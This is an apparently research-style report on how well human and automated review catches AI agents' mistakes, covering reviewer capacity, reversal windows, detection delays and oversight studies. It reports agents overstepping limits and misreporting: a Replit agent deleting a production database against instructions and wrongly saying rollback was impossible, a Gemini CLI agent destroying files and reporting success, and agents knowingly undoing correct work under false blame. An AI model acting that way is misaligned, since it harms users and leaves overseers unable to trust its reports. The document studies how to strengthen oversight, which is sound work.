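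Bartolucci and Vivo note that Kingman's approximation for irregular arrivals changes only the middle term of the formula. The effect can be large. Suppose the 95 refunds an hour arrive in batches of 20 instead of one at a time, because agents submit them at the end of a session. The average time in the system rises by a factor of (1 + 20)/2, from 12 minutes to about two hours, even though utilisation is still 95%. Spreading the same reviews over the session would reduce the delay without adding to the reviewers' work.

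Reviewing only during office hours creates a more predictable burst of work. Suppose agents issue 20 refunds an hour around the clock, and the team checks 100 an hour from nine to five on weekdays. Over a week, 3,360 refunds arrive and the team can check 4,000, so utilisation is 84%. But if the team has to check each refund within an hour, it can meet that deadline only for refunds issued during office hours or in the hour before they begin. The team can therefore check at most 27% of refunds in time, whatever order it chooses.

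A 24-hour review window covers weeknights but not weekends. By nine on Monday morning, 1,280 refunds are waiting, and the window has closed on the 800 issued between five on Friday afternoon and nine on Sunday morning. A team that works in order of arrival spends all of Monday on those 800. It first reviews a refund in time at three on Tuesday afternoon, falls behind its deadlines again overnight and clears the backlog only on Wednesday evening. Over the week, it reviews 52% of refunds in time.

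If the team skips the expired refunds on Monday morning, it can examine all the others in time, and the share rises to 76%. Moving one hour from each weekday to a shift from noon to five on Saturday would raise it to 90% without adding hours. Hiring more people for the weekday shifts wouldn't reduce the remaining losses, because those refunds expire while the office is empty.

### How much spare capacity

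The formula for lateness can be turned around to find the capacity a team needs. For no more than 1% of refunds to be late,

> μ − λ ≥ ln(100)/d ≈ 4.6/d

With a one-hour window, the team needs capacity for about five spare reviews an hour. That is almost 50% above average arrivals for a team that receives ten refunds an hour, but less than half a per cent for one that receives 1,000. With a 24-hour window, one spare review every five hours is enough. Reviewers with a day to respond therefore need spare capacity mainly for surges, holidays and illness, rather than for random variation.

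Call centres face a harder task because callers notice a wait of one minute. They often use the square-root staffing rule. If R is the number of people who would be just enough to handle average demand with no idle time, the rule is

> Staff = R + β√R

The number β (beta) sets the quality of service. With β = 1, roughly a quarter of arrivals have to wait at all.

| Staff needed just to keep up (R) | Staff under the rule, β = 1 | Utilisation |
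|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 6 | 67% |
| 25 | 30 | 83% |
| 100 | 110 | 91% |
| 400 | 420 | 95% |

Large teams can safely run closer to full capacity than small ones, because chance variations in workload partly cancel out. If ten companies each had enough work for four reviewers, they would need 60 people in total under the rule if they staffed separately, but about 47 if they shared a team. But a shared team may know less about each company's business and so recognise fewer mistakes.

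For the refund team with 95 arrivals an hour, R is 19 and the rule gives between 23 and 24 reviewers. If the team has an hour to examine each refund, 20 reviewers may be enough. It would want three or four more if the window were only a few minutes, or if it had to recover quickly from surges. Clearing a backlog takes its size divided by μ − λ, so a backlog of 200 takes 40 hours with 20 reviewers and about ten hours with 23.

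### Real reviewers and real mistakes

Treating a team as one fast reviewer underestimates delays when individual reviews are long. With 20 reviewers and 95 refunds an hour, a queueing formula for several servers gives a 0.5% chance that a refund's review hasn't started within an hour and a 3.2% chance that it hasn't finished. The single-reviewer model puts the chance of not finishing at 0.7%. The team's figure is higher because review times are modeled as an exponential distribution with an average of 12 minutes, so a few reviews take an hour by themselves.

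The percentages also apply to a queue that has reached a steady state. That takes less than a day at 95 arrivals an hour, but at 99 it takes roughly 400 hours of unchanged conditions, which few companies have. The 37% is therefore more useful as a warning about running so close to full capacity than as a forecast for a particular day.

Many models also assume that the harm from delay grows gradually. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which studies tasks that software passes to human experts, assumes that congestion cost never falls as the queue lengthens and typically rises at an increasing rate. This is reasonable when the harm is customer annoyance. But when a refund can be cancelled only within a reversal window, another hour in the queue does little harm if the window stays open, a great deal if it closes during that hour, and usually little if it has already closed.

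All the calculations above assume that reviewers work equally well however long the queue is. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?*, tested a system for which this assumption is plausible, because the auditors were AI models. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, assigned scarce hospital beds to pairs of simulated patients who differed only in a trait such as nationality or religion. Separate copies of the model audited the decisions. When auditors had unlimited capacity, they examined all the biased outcomes and caught 81.6% of them. When they could review only one decision per time step, they examined 65.6% of the biased outcomes and caught 85.7% of those, so they missed more bias because of the queue, not because their judgement got worse.

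Arslan then made the auditors start with the riskiest-looking decisions, such as denials of treatment, and they examined 91.7% of the biased outcomes with the same capacity. However, the multi-agent runs produced only 70 biased outcomes, and the rise in the share the auditors caught, from 56.2% to 79.2%, could be due to chance. People under pressure may not keep their accuracy as these auditors did. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that when decisions arrive much faster than anyone can verify them, approval becomes a formality.

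Wrong actions are also unlikely to be spread evenly over time. If an agent starts misreading the refund policy, it may issue 25 extra refunds an hour, nearly all of them wrong. Those refunds then overload the queue, so they arrive when reviewers are least likely to reach them.

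## How long actions can be undone and how long errors take to surface

The refund team had an hour to cancel each payment. Real reversal windows range from five seconds to a few months, and some actions have none. Even a long window helps only if someone notices the mistake before it closes, and in some fields noticing takes months.

### Published windows

Some undo buttons only delay the action. Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* explains that an "Undo" link appears for a few seconds after someone presses send. Gmail holds the message back during that time. Once Gmail sends it, the sender can't recall it, according to the University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail*.

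Other systems keep a copy of the earlier state. Google Drive moves deleted files to a trash folder, which it now empties automatically (Google, 2020). An administrator can still restore a file for a few weeks after that, according to Google's *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users*. RDS, Amazon's cloud database service, lets companies restore a database to any second within a period they choose (AWS, *Backing up and restoring your Amazon RDS DB instance*). The default period is seven days for databases created in the web console, but one day for those created through the command line or the programming interface (AWS, *Backup retention period*). Agents usually use one of those two, so a database that an agent sets up may well have the shorter period.

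Payment rules give some people a right to their money back. In the US, companies collect many bills by bank debit, which pulls money from the payer's account under the rules of the payments association Nacha. Consumers have much longer than companies to return a debit, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024). The sender can also reverse a wrong debit, but only for a few days (*Payments Hot Tip*, 2024). Debit cards come under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers. Its period for reporting an error starts when the bank sends the statement, according to Nacha's *Which 60 Days is It?*, so a customer with monthly statements may have up to three months from the payment to report one.

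Instant payments come with no such right. For FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant-payment service, a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2021) required the recipient's bank to make the money available as soon as it accepted a payment. The Fed acknowledged the "irrevocable, real-time nature" of these payments, according to PYMNTS's *FedNow Will Let Banks Delay Instant Payments to Prevent Fraud*. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2024) include a message for requesting a return, but the recipient may already have spent the money.

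The owner of a leaked password or access key can cancel it, but can't retrieve copies or reverse what someone has already done with it. Owners are also often slow to cancel these credentials. ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), an article on Verizon's annual study of data breaches, gives a median of 94 days to deal with secrets exposed in a GitHub code repository.

| Action | Who can undo it | Time available | Source |
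|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email in Gmail | Sender | 5 seconds by default, 30 at most | Google |
| Deleting a file from Google Drive | User, then administrator | 30 days, then another 25 | Google |
| Changing an RDS database | Customer | 1 to 35 days | AWS |
| Sending a wrong bank debit | Sender | 5 banking days after settlement | *Payments Hot Tip* |
| Receiving a wrong bank debit | Payer, through the bank | 2 days for companies, 60 for consumers | Nacha |
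| Error on a debit card | Consumer, through the bank | 60 days from the statement | Nacha |
| Instant payment on FedNow | Nobody by right | None | Federal Register |
| Leaking a credential | Nobody | None, though cancelling it prevents further use | ASIS International |

### Why less of the window is usable

An undo can remain available long after it stops being practical. Suppose the furniture shop takes 20 orders a day, and its agent corrupts the price list on Monday morning. If the owner notices on Tuesday morning, she can restore the database to just before the mistake, but the restored copy will lack 20 orders. By Sunday morning it would lack 120. According to AWS, an RDS restore creates a new database, so she still has the orders in the old one. But she has to work out which entries to copy across and which of them depend on the wrong prices. At some point, correcting the old database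 by hand takes less work than restoring it.

A restore also can't recall emails that quoted the wrong price, or reverse a financial system's incorrect trades, an example from Vanlightly's *Remediation*.

Rolling back the agent itself has further limits. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that a restored agent can repeat actions it has already taken, including payments. In 35 of their own 95 failed runs, returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have gone wrong again.

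The backups and logs may also be gone by the time anyone needs them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of a year of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that ransomware groups now delete backups from cloud storage. An agent with permission to delete backups could do the same by accident. Kutscher also describes attackers who stayed inside networks for nearly 400 days. Companies that kept their logs for the standard 90 days could no longer tell how the attackers got in or trace everything they did.

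### How long errors go unnoticed

The most extensive figures on how long detection takes come from security and fraud. In the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, attackers spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them, up from 11 a year earlier. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers.

IBM's annual survey found much longer times. Organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that the survey covered 602 organisations with an incident between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM's average and Mandiant's median aren't directly comparable because the two companies studied different incidents and a few very long cases raise an average much more than a median.

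Fraud by employees, managers and owners takes longer still to surface. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners of 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, found a median of 12 months from the start of a fraud to its detection. False expense claims lasted a median of 18 months, even though employers normally have the claims in their own records. Median losses rose with the delay, from $40,000 for frauds caught within six months to $100,000 for those caught in the next six.

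Employers detected fraud sooner when they were looking for it. The median time to detection was six months for surveillance or monitoring, seven for automated monitoring of transactions and eight for reconciling accounts. It was 12 months for tip-offs, which accounted for 43% of all detections, and 24 when the police told the employer. Part of the difference may come from the kinds of fraud each method can find.

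Errors by agents may surface sooner than these figures suggest, because fraudsters usually hide what they do. Only 11% of ACFE's cases involved no concealment, whereas the shop's agent recorded its £400 refund in the log. But the figures leave out cases that nobody has discovered yet, so they probably understate how long errors of the same kind last.

### Agents that deleted or corrupted data

One well-known accident with an agent came to light quickly. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, although he had told it not to change anything. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered his data. If he had believed the agent, he would have given up data he could still restore. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew's *How reversible is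 an agentic mistake?* (2026) that the agent had hallucinated the answer, and that the company had since made sure it searched Replit's documentation.

A few days later, Vanlightly came across a user who had asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved the files one by one to a folder that didn't exist, which destroyed them. It then looked in the old folder, found it empty and reported success. The user saw at once that everything was gone and asked the agent to undo the move, but it was still acting as if the new folder existed. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may need people or systems that don't depend on the agent that caused the damage.

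People notice missing files more easily than corrupted ones. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested edits that identify their target by line number, such as "replace lines 40–52." If the file had shifted by one line since the agent read it, the edit silently corrupted the file in 99.1% of trials. Edits that quoted the exact code they were meant to replace failed visibly when it didn't match. Althoubi shifted the lines on purpose, so we can't infer how often agents corrupt files in practice. But the silent failures show how an agent can report success and leave damage that surfaces only when somebody runs or reads the affected code.

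Agents' errors also tend to persist for a long time. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median delay before an error produced a visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agent typically changed its next step but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

### The chance of catching an error in time

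The share of errors that someone catches in time is the share of latencies shorter than the window. Suppose that a hidden error is equally likely to surface on any day, however long it has been there. Latency then follows an exponential distribution. If the median latency is m days and the window is w days,

> P(caught in time) = P(latency < w) = 1 − 2^(−w/m)

If the median time to discovery is 10 days, half the errors are still hidden after 10 days, a quarter after 20 and an eighth after 30. So 87.5% of errors surface within a 30-day window, 38% within a seven-day window and 7% within a one-day window. The formula counts discovery by any route, including customer complaints, whereas the earlier product of four factors counted only review. In both cases, someone still has to undo the action successfully.

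Review and repair use up part of the window for undoing an action. If they take three days, the share of errors caught in time falls from 87.5% to 85% with a 30-day window, but from 38% to 24% with a seven-day window.

Real latencies often have a longer tail, because the obvious errors surface first and the remaining ones are harder to find. The last column below shows a log-normal distribution with the same median of 10 days. The natural logarithm of the latency follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of errors surface between 1.4 and 74 days after they occur.

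| Window | Caught, exponential latency | Caught, long-tailed latency |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 day | 7% | 12% |
| 7 days | 38% | 43% |
| 30 days | 87.5% | 71% |
| 60 days | 98% | 81% |
| 90 days | 99.8% | 86% |

Short windows catch slightly more errors in the long-tailed case than in the exponential case because more errors surface almost immediately, but long windows catch fewer. Catching 95% of errors takes a 43-day window in the exponential case and about 270 days in the long-tailed case. A company that knows only its median latency can't tell which window it needs.

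ACFE's fraud cases have a similar but milder tail. Within a year, 56% of the frauds had surfaced. Of the frauds still hidden at the start of each later year, 50% surfaced in the second year, 41% in the third, 31% in the fourth and 44% in the fifth. These figures are calculated from ACFE's rounded percentages. With an exponential distribution, the rate would have been the same every year.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many errors would surface within existing recovery windows if they took as long to detect as security intrusions. At Mandiant's overall median of 14 days, 82% would surface within RDS's maximum window of 35 days, and 29% within the seven-day default. At the 122-day median for espionage, only 18% would surface within even the maximum window.

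When an agent repeats the same error, people can usually still undo the latest cases. If it wrongly debited a consumer once a day for a year before anyone noticed, the 60-day right of return would cover only about 16% of the debits, and the rest would be too old to return.

Extending the time in which an action can be undone is often easier than detecting errors faster. If detection times follow an exponential distribution with a median of 10 days, raising RDS backup retention from one day to 35 increases the share of errors caught in time from 7% to 91%, but also increases storage costs. Companies can also make actions reversible that previously were not. The consultant CJ Combs told IT Brew about a cleaning company whose agent sometimes risked overwriting good records. He added a second agent that puts new records in a temporary store, where an employee can undo a mistake.

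### Undoing commands or checking before they count

The calculation assumes that whoever sees an error recognises it and acts. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Shall We Approve?* with coding agents in October 2026. They wrote 102 tasks in which a user makes an ordinary request, such as running a database migration, but the tool the agent has to run also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command.

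With YoloFS, the agent saw a summary of its file changes after each command and could undo them. With Caper, the software first took a snapshot and ran the command in a sealed environment without network access. A second AI model then read a short report of what the command had changed. If the model approved, the changes became permanent; otherwise, the software restored the snapshot and gave the agent the reason.

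| Arrangement | Runs that ended in harm | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---:|---:|
| No checks | 71.6% | 17.6% |
| YoloFS: the agent sees changes and can undo them | 35.3% | 22.5% |
| Caper in Claude Code | 6.9% | 40.2% |
| Caper in the researchers' own software | 7.8% | 60.8% |

The third row is the fairest comparison with YoloFS because both ran inside Claude Code. Agents using YoloFS undid changes in 66 of the 102 runs, and only three of those runs ended in harm. Of the 36 runs without an undo, 33 ended in harm. The undo therefore worked nearly every time agents used it, and most of the remaining harm came from agents that left the damage in place after seeing a summary of it. A person with no stake in the agent's plan might have recognised more of the damage, but Wu and colleagues didn't test human reviewers.

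The experiment also gives some support to Patil and colleagues' argument that outcomes are easier to judge than proposals. When Caper's second model saw the conversation and the command but not the effects, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report of effects, those figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. In one case, the report showed a database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB during a migration, which revealed that the tool was deleting tables.

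Undoing commands afterwards did not measurably reduce harm in a second set of 682 tasks, which included leaked credentials as well as damaged files. Harm occurred in 21.2% of these tasks with YoloFS and 19.7% without any checks, a difference of about ten tasks that could be chance. Wu and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to credentials that nobody could take back once the agent had sent them. Caper reduced harm to 6.7%, partly because its sealed environment stopped the agent from sending credentials.

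Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, far less than the wait for a person. But Caper can try out a command only if its effects stay inside the sealed environment. An agent can't pay a refund there and see whether the customer received the right amount. A tool could also behave well during the trial and cause harm later, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

Some checks don't require a trial run. Althoubi built a tool for editing code that refuses any edit whose location is uncertain. It silently changed the wrong place once in 8,320 trials, but it also rejected some valid edits. The tool doesn't check whether an edit is a good idea, so a reviewer still has to.

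### When the reversal is the mistake

Undoing an action can damage work that was correct. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tested how agents respond to false accusations in 365 tasks. In each task, the agent began with correct work, either its own or somebody else's, and then received a message blaming that work for a later problem. The files contained reasons to keep the work, but the facts needed to settle the question were in an outside system that the agent couldn't reach. The right response was to change nothing and ask for evidence.

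Agents damaged the correct work in 12.5% of runs with the best of 14 models, Claude Sonnet 5, and in 60.06% with the worst, MiniMax-M2.7. The agents sometimes foresaw the damage. In one task, a manager wrongly blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that there was no replacement certificate and that removing the existing one would disable secure connections, but it did so anyway and took the site's secure version offline. Accusations from people in authority led to more damage than other kinds of pressure, such as urgency. This is worrying because an agent may well treat a reviewer as an authority.

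False positives in review could therefore do a lot of damage. Suppose reviewers flag 100 actions, 20 of them wrong, and tell the agent that all 100 caused problems. At the lowest rate in the test, the agent would damage 10 of the 80 correct actions. At the highest, it would damage 48, more than twice the number of errors it was supposed to fix. The real figures could be lower, since agents can often check facts that were unavailable in the test.

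Mao and colleagues also tested safeguards on two of the models. A written rule requiring the agent to find new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work cut the share of damaged runs from 42% to 13%. A software gate cut it from 42% to 11% by blocking the next irreversible action whenever the agent's recent messages suggested that it had accepted blame or ignored evidence.

But every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that refused all corrections would have scored perfectly. The results don't show how many justified reversals the rule or the gate would prevent. Each prevented reversal would leave a real error in place while the time to undo it ran out.

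## Whether reviewers examine what they sign off

A reviewer who opens the £400 refund in time still has to notice that it is wrong. Review software usually records only that she opened the entry and clicked a button, which takes about a second if she doesn't compare the amount with the customer's message. To find out how often reviewers check, researchers have to plant a mistake and see who catches it.

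### One dangerous command

Anthropic reported such a test in August 2026, when it announced that Claude Code would stop asking users to approve each step. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

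The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only six of the 116 that it let through (5%). Six is a small number, but the difference suggests that people do worse than their average on the mistakes that get past an automatic filter, which are the ones a company with such a filter leaves for people to find. Adding all 1,053 testers to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

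There are two reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to review after the fact. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a careless approval had no consequences for them, and a developer protecting her own database might read more closely. They also judged commands before the commands ran. Someone who reads the log afterward sees results, which were easier for the AI reviewer in Wu and colleagues' experiment to judge than proposals.

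The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret than it looks because Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic was also justifying a change to its product, and it compared the classifier with inattentive people. It doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, and without that figure a classifier that blocked everything would look perfect. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic concedes in that post that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully,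 though the August study suggests that few people do.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

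### Commands and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading, but the rate alone can't show that, because a perfect reviewer will also approve 97% of requests if 97% are harmless.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task. Preference explains part of the difference from permission requests, since a user may reject a safe plan because she would rather do the job another way, while few people have preferences about a command that lists the files in a folder. Still, users who reject plans this often are evidently reading them. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, while a permission request shows one technical step.

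Review may reveal very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 31 reports, the study attributes the problem to approval requests that showed a command but not its effects. For example, running a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. In 80 reports, the user had turned off approval requests, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session.

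Software professionals interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. The study warns tool makers not to mistake such approvals for growing trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, reports that even those who say agents have reduced their workload often find supervising the agents mentally demanding.

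All this suggests that review after the fact should show people something they can judge. The furniture shop's owner could get 46 log entries, or a one-line note that the agent issued six refunds, one of them for more than the customer had paid. The note takes less time to read and makes the mistake much harder to miss.

A good summary won't reveal every mistake, though. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh visited, a researcher checks agents' analyses of walking fruit flies with a plot of the two front legs. A fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls, and he can see at a glance if they don't. But an agent can shift every label by one video frame, because the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one. The plot still looks plausible, even though each label now describes the wrong moment. The same laboratory nearly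 accepted the analysis in which one fly represented the whole group, which the lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong."

### Rare mistakes, long watches and trusted machines

Psychologists studied why people overlook things long before anyone reviewed AI agents. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search images in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets the volunteers missed quadrupled. Later studies found the same effect in radiologists and airport security officers. When targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of them, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

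People are also more likely to miss a target of a kind that rarely appears. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an airport-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Thirty of these each appeared in fewer than 0.15% of searches, and players spotted them 27% of the time. They spotted items that appeared in more than 1% of searches 92% of the time. An agent's mistakes could be fairly common overall and still include many kinds that a reviewer almost never sees. She may become good at spotting wrong refund amounts and still overlook an account with a new name.

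The effect seems to have several causes. Searchers get used to answering "nothing there" and sometimes do so before they have finished looking. Their minds also wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked the attention of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

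People may do much better when wrong actions are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's test. The rarity of wrong actions in Anthropic's test probably explains some of that gap, but Yan's participants also read plain descriptions instead of commands and made only 18 decisions.

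Attention also fades with time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock-like dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They noticed fewer jumps after the first half hour. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in such experiments vanish, while a screener's image stays on the display until she moves on. A log entry also stays, so Mackworth's results apply most directly to someone watching an agent work, while the research on rare targets applies better to someone reading its log afterwards.

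A reviewer may also trust the machine over her own judgement. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it includes failing to notice a problem because the machine hasn't flagged it. In a 1999 flight-simulation experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some volunteers an automated aid that announced most of the events they had to respond to. When the aid failed to announce an event, they were far more likely to miss it than volunteers who had no aid. A reviewer may similarly miss a problem when an agent reports success.

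Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this research with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more work a machine takes over, the less practice its supervisor gets and the less able they are to step in when it fails. Better agents could worsen this problem by making mistakes rarer. That isn't a reason to prefer worse agents, since a reviewer who misses five of ten mistakes still lets through more harm than one who misses both of two. But a company can't assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of mistakes after an upgrade as before.

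Security teams and hospitals call a related problem alert fatigue. An analyst who has dismissed a hundred false alarms tends to give the next alert less thought, and doctors routinely override warnings about drug interactions. The share of alerts dismissed has the same weakness as the 97% approval rate, because dismissing a false alarm is the right decision. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks have begun to worry that their employees will stop noticing the mistakes of AI models that are usually right.

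### 1.2 seconds a claim

An employer can design human sign-off so that it is a formality even when reviewers aren't tired. In 2023, ProPublica reported on a system called PxDx at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the US. Software compared the diagnosis on each bill with the tests Cigna considered necessary for it. If they didn't match, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a company doctor to sign. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said signing 50 at a time took ten seconds.

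At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours to review. If the doctors had spent two minutes on each patient's file, they would have needed 10,000 hours. The company kept a monthly scorecard of how many cases each doctor had cleared. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months.

A Cigna doctor signed the letter refusing to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed that he had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

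Cigna told ProPublica that the outlet's reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say Cigna's doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a longer statement, Cigna said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It said that nobody goes without treatment, because the check happens afterwards, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Cigna also said that the software only matches codes and that medical directors review the mismatches.

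If the list of tests is sound, a careful doctor would uphold most of the denials, so the harm may be smaller than the 300,000 figure suggests. But the statement doesn't dispute the 1.2-second figure or explain what a doctor could examine in that time. If the doctors only confirm the software's decisions, they can't catch its mistakes.

Policyholders sued Cigna, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and the judge rejected Cigna's argument that it met this requirement because its doctors used the software. He decided only whether the claims were plausible, not whether they were true. In August 2026, when the two sides proposed new deadlines in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026),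 they were still questioning witnesses, and the court had not yet decided whether the suit could become a class action.

### People who check and still miss

Cigna's doctors hardly looked at the claims, but *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people who did look at the work. The 36 participants received six short Python programming tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In two others, the checks failed and a comment described the problem. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

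Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. They also did some work in the other cases. The table shows their progress from looking at the code to fixing it.

| Step reached | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---:|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
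| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

The other two fixes came from people who hadn't run a targeted test. The largest drop is between the second and third rows, where 25 checks were too general to help much. In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. A reviewer has to think of that test, just as Cigna's doctors, even with two minutes per file, would have needed to know what to look for.

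In five tasks, participants had the evidence on the screen but didn't see what it meant. Hiring people who know the work may help. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants mostly did not know when they had failed, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived. Seeing a check fail may have made them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a failed check, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

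The results also depend heavily on which defects the study used. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. Four of the six tasks contained a defect. Defects are much rarer in real agents' work, so reviewers have less reason to suspect any particular item.

### When more review lets more through

If care declines with the number of items, sending a person more of them can make things worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation to find out when. It assumes that a reviewer catches every dangerous action until she has seen C items, and then becomes less reliable with each one:

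> Chance of catching item number n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With C = 25, the simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th item, half of them at the 50th and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 coding actions. He had labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. Actions above a chosen score went to the reviewer, and the rest went ahead unchecked.

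| Items before care declines (C) | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, fewer dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw about two-thirds of the list than when she saw all of it.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and ten of them, spread evenly through the log, are wrong. By the same formula, a reviewer with C = 25 who reads all 200 entries catches 38% of the mistakes on average, or about four. If software cuts the list to 50 entries that include eight of the mistakes, she catches 87% of those, or seven. She never sees the two mistakes the software dropped, but she still catches about three more than before because she has 150 fewer entries to read. If the software picked 50 entries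 at random, they would include only two or three mistakes and she would catch about two. Shortening the list therefore helps only if whoever shortens it is reasonably good at finding mistakes.

Turan's simulation involved no people. He assumed the decline in the formula, and says that the result follows from it. He also assumed that a fresh reviewer never errs, which the results from Anthropic's testers contradict. If reviewers instead catch 17% of mistakes in the first 50 entries and 5% after that, roughly as the testers did, a reviewer still does better with the shorter list, but catches only 1.4 of the ten mistakes, compared with 0.8 on the longer one. Cutting the reviewer's workload would then matter less than finding out why she misses most mistakes even when she has just started.

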